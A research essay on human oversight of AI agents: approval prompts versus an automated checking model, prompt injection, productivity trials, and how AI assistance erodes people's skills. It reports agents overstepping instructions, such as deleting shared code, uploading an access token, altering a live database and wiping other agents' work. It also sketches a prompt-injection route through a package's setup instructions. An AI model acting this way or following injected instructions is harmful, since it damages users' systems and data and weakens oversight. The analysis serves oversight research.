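The argument for frequent approval is that a person can refuse an action before it happens, whereas an interruption may come too late. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Someone who read and understood an approval request could have prevented any of these actions.

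The argument against asking people to approve each action is that they stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the model that checks actions in auto mode.

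| | Checking model blocked it | Checking model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the model blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands the model missed were also harder for people to catch. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the loss of attention seen in other long monitoring tasks.

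Suppose a dangerous command comes up once every ten working days. One would get through about every 12 working days at the testers' refusal rate, and about every 91 with the checking model.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work because they didn't own the code, had no project to protect and knew they were in a study. A developer working on a live shop would probably refuse more requests. Anthropic, which sells the product, also ran the comparison. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests lead people to click without thinking, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still passed the check and asks for more independent evidence.

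Willison worries most about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison gives an example that might still work. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the download program steals data. A person asked to approve the download would see what looks like an ordinary project setup step.

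The checking model also did worse on real mistakes. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

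Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most jobs but checks each action himself when the agent is working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked better.

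His habit suggests a compromise of asking rarely, and only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Vorwerck describes similar choices elsewhere. The Nuro engineer reviews anything the agent writes to other teams before it goes out, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples don't show how common the practice is.

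If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, they would make few requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, which would mean about five requests in a day of 600 actions. A person who sees five requests, each with real consequences, has more reason to read them than one who sees 300. These studies haven't tested whether people then catch more of the dangerous ones, and the rule depends on software correctly identifying which actions are irreversible.

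People seem to engage more with plans than with single permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Greater attention may explain only part of the difference, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with and rejecting one may just mean asking for a change. Still, users who reject plans this often clearly have some influence over the work.

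### Does adding a person, or an agent, improve the work?

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) compared agents that worked with a person to agents that worked alone. When working together, the person and the agent could each send a message or act at any time. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's work to that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for analysing tables of data and 66% for writing a research paper's review of earlier work.

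The gain was largest for travel, perhaps because a good itinerary depends on what the traveller likes, and the agent can find that out only by asking. People may also favour a plan they helped to make. The agents date from 2024, and newer ones working alone would be a stronger baseline. The comparison shows that a person improved the agent's work, but not whether the pair did better than the person would have alone.

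A trial in early 2025 tested that second comparison with 16 experienced software developers. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 40%. The tools therefore did not produce even augmentation in speed.

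That result is now out of date. METR (2026), the research group that ran the original trial, began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the new trial will underestimate the average gain.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall. The estimate was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so they had some idea of where it would help. Both estimates are limited by who took part. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it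 did a year earlier, but that METR's data are very weak evidence of how much.

Companies report far larger changes in output. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50. Longer code is unlikely to account for the whole increase, but the increase doesn't mean that productivity grew eightfold.

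### How much steering remains?

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The figure doesn't measure how much work people do, since steering could mean anything from one sentence of instruction to hours of correction.

Tests on office work show why people might still be needed. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% of the available marks in October. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six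 models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to leave the final review to the agent that did the work.

A large software rewrite needed much less human work for its size. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate the 535,496 lines of code, which the agents translated in 11 days. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and no team did the same job for comparison.

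He did much of his work before the agents wrote any code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and the discussion became a written guide for the other agents. Then he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

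When Sumner started on all the files, the agents began interfering with one another within about two minutes. One set aside unfinished changes that others were working on, and another wiped out changes. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid the commands responsible, and did not repair the files by hand. He then restarted the work with 64 agents in four separate copies of the project.

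For most of the 11 days, he read samples of the output and corrected the process whenever he found a recurring fault. Approving each change would have been impractical. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute and saved 6,502 sets of changes, so spending one minute on each set would have taken about ten hours a day.

Sumner could work this way because the old program defined what the new one should do, and a test suite with about a million checks could show where the two differed. Nuro's overnight agents have a similar advantage, since they try to improve a score that a computer can calculate. Epoch's research tasks have no such test, so someone has to judge whether an idea is new or a finding matters, which takes much of the same expertise as doing the task.

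## What does sharing control do to the person's own skill?

People usually learn to judge a task by doing it, and in a shared system the machine does part of it. Abbink and colleagues list loss of skill among the problems that researchers identified in aviation decades ago. An expert can lose a skill, and a beginner may never acquire it. Researchers can't detect either problem from the combined score of the person and machine, so they have to test the person alone.

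### When a robot guides the hand

The longest-running research concerns movement. In *haptic guidance*, a robot pushes a person's hand towards the correct path while they practise. In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed the *guidance hypothesis*, which is that help improves performance while it is present but can weaken what people retain. They were writing about feedback on learners' results, and later researchers applied the idea to physical help.

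One explanation is that guided learners get little practice at noticing and correcting their own errors. Another is that the body adapts to the robot's forces. *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative* points out that this adaptation interferes with movement once the forces stop. For example, if a wheelchair's joystick always pulls left at a bend, the user may learn to push too weakly.

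A *retention test* measures what people can do later, without the help. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* reports an experiment in which three groups practised tracing a curve. A robot reduced one group's errors and increased another's, while the third group practised without it. The group with increased errors did worst during practice. In a retention test a day later, with no robot forces, that group traced more accurately than the group with reduced errors. Neither group differed significantly from the one that had practised without the robot, so the experiment doesn't show that reducing errors was worse than using no robot.

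Physical guidance may also teach people little more than watching does. Liu, Cramer and Reinkensmeyer (2006), in *Learning to perform a new movement with robotic assistance*, had 20 people learn a path through the air. Sometimes the robot moved their arm along the path, and sometimes they only watched the robot. Both kinds of practice reduced their errors by 30% to 40%, with no significant difference between them. When people then repeated the path without further demonstrations, they became less accurate within a few attempts.

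Guidance helps people learn some skills. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* describes a joystick that helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair, and cites a pinball experiment in which guidance helped less skilled players. Guidance probably helps by teaching timing, since a push on the hand can show a learner exactly when to start a turn.

These results favour strong help for beginners that fades as they improve. Rehabilitation engineers often use a rule of this form:

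$$G_{n+1} = f\,G_n + g\,e_n$$

$G_n$ is the strength of the guidance on attempt $n$, and $e_n$ is the size of the person's error. The factor $f$, between 0 and 1, reduces the guidance after each attempt, and $g$ sets how much an error adds back. If $f$ is 0.8, $g$ is 0.5 and the guidance starts at 10, it drops to 8 after a perfect attempt but stays at 10 after an error of 4.

Help can also adapt within a single attempt. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* tested two kinds of robot help on 40 people learning to hit targets with a virtual pendulum. One robot calculated a path for each target and pushed people back towards it. The other recalculated the best path 80 times a second from wherever the person was. People learned the task better with the second robot, which let them vary their movements more freely.

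### Doctors who search with and without AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopies with AI that highlights possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

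Doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

This design can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors working without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were busier and may have seen patients with fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a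 loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In the colonoscopies done with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been searching less well even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the later period would conclude that AI raised detection by about three percentage points. If AI does weaken unaided searching, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it may exaggerate its benefit.

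Later studies did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
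|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from before to after. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been practising for well over a year by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

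Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The doctors in their study had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have searched less carefully without it. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), weakens this explanation. It covered a centre that put AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But this study wasn't randomized either, and three years of experience could have offset some harm from the AI.

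### Students with two kinds of chatbot

Experiments on beginners provide stronger evidence about cause. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only materials such as textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

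| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The exam figures show that unrestricted access harmed learning in this setting. Practice scores can be misleading, since GPT Tutor more than doubled them without a detectable benefit in the exam. The experiment can't show which safeguard prevented the harm, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, had added teaching material and also didn't give students the answers. Some of the harm may have come from GPT-4's mistakes in mathematics rather than from how easily students could get answers.

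Similar results have since appeared with adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these three problems, while the control group solved 74%. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved very few practice problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, where the AI could solve the practice problems for them.

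The second experiment used a test before the AI was available to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. People in the AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but only the first difference was significant. Scores varied with how people said they had used the AI:

| Use of AI in practice | People | Solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
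| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| None, though available | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results can't show that asking for answers harms skill or that asking for hints is safe. Those who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, which had no AI, so they were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start.

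### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill people learn at work. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they had more practice at fixing them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

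The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
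| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Because participants were randomly assigned, access to AI probably caused the lower average. Random assignment doesn't show what caused the differences within the table, where people chose their own approach and some groups had only two or three members. The study took only about an hour. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no future need for Trio, so many had little reason to learn it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

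A pilot with 20 people had found an even larger loss on the quiz, but no independent group has yet repeated the experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, practice records that suggested heavier reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth, but this was not the case for those who had qualified for major contests. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards this kind of practice was associated with better results without AI. The study is observational, so strong programmers may use AI in a way that helps them learn, or they might have improved anyway.

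### Learning from the machine

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by 1.85%, which was not a significant gain. Unlike the students with GPT Base, the people who got ChatGPT's help couldn't ask a chatbot to do the next problem.

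A machine's way of doing a task may also be better than the person's. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues built a robot arm that tries to guide the user towards a better goal but gives way if the user insists. The robot estimates the user's *adaptability*, α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot move towards it.

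Suppose the robot starts by treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, for an average of 0.5. A user with adaptability α keeps to their own goal with probability 1 − α. If the user clearly keeps to their goal once, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25. If they do so again, it falls to about 0.17.

The robot weighs this estimate against the penalty for disagreeing. In the experiment, the better goal gave a reward of 11 and the other gave 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. Ignoring discounting, about three steps of disagreement cancel out the better goal's advantage. The robot therefore persists with a user who seems likely to switch and soon yields to one who doesn't.

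Fifty-one people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people were steering towards the better bottle by the third and last trial. With a robot that always followed the user's preference, 2 of 17 changed goals at any point. A third robot went to the better bottle whatever the user did. People trusted this robot less than the adaptive one, but trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed the user's preference.

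The experiment shows that a robot can change what people do without losing their trust, but not that they learned why the other bottle was better. They could not tell the reason from the bottles themselves, and nobody tested them without the robot. A robot that was wrong about which bottle was better could have led the same nine people to the worse one.

### A weaker check later

These findings matter for oversight because a person who supervises a machine needs some of the skill the machine replaces. If that skill fades, the person may catch fewer of the machine's errors, even when paying full attention. This argument has four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

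| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who use AI get less practice at finding and fixing errors | Measured in programmers, over about an hour |
| Less practice leaves them less able to work alone | Randomized trials show lower unaided scores after AI use, but don't isolate lost practice as the cause; studies of experts conflict |
| People with less skill catch fewer machine errors | Less experienced radiologists accepted more wrong suggestions, but nobody had measured a loss of skill caused by AI |
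| The loss grows over years until oversight fails | Not measured |

Shen and Tamkin come closest to connecting the first three links, because their quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, though not whether they would catch an AI's errors in real work. They expect agents that write whole programs to reduce learning further, because people do even less of the work, but their experiment used only a chat assistant.

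Records of ordinary use can't easily show how AI affects people's own skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it, while experiments measure learning in far fewer people. A direct test would randomly assign workers to work with or without AI for months, then ask both groups to check the same AI output containing known errors.

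Fading skill need not make the overall result worse if the machine improves fast enough. If a supervisor who used to catch 80% of the machine's errors now catches 60%, the share that gets through doubles from 20% to 40%, so the machine has to make half as many errors to keep the number of missed errors the same.

Regular work without AI is an obvious way to preserve skill, but nobody has shown how much is enough. The Polish doctors already had AI-free days, and their detection rate on those days still fell.
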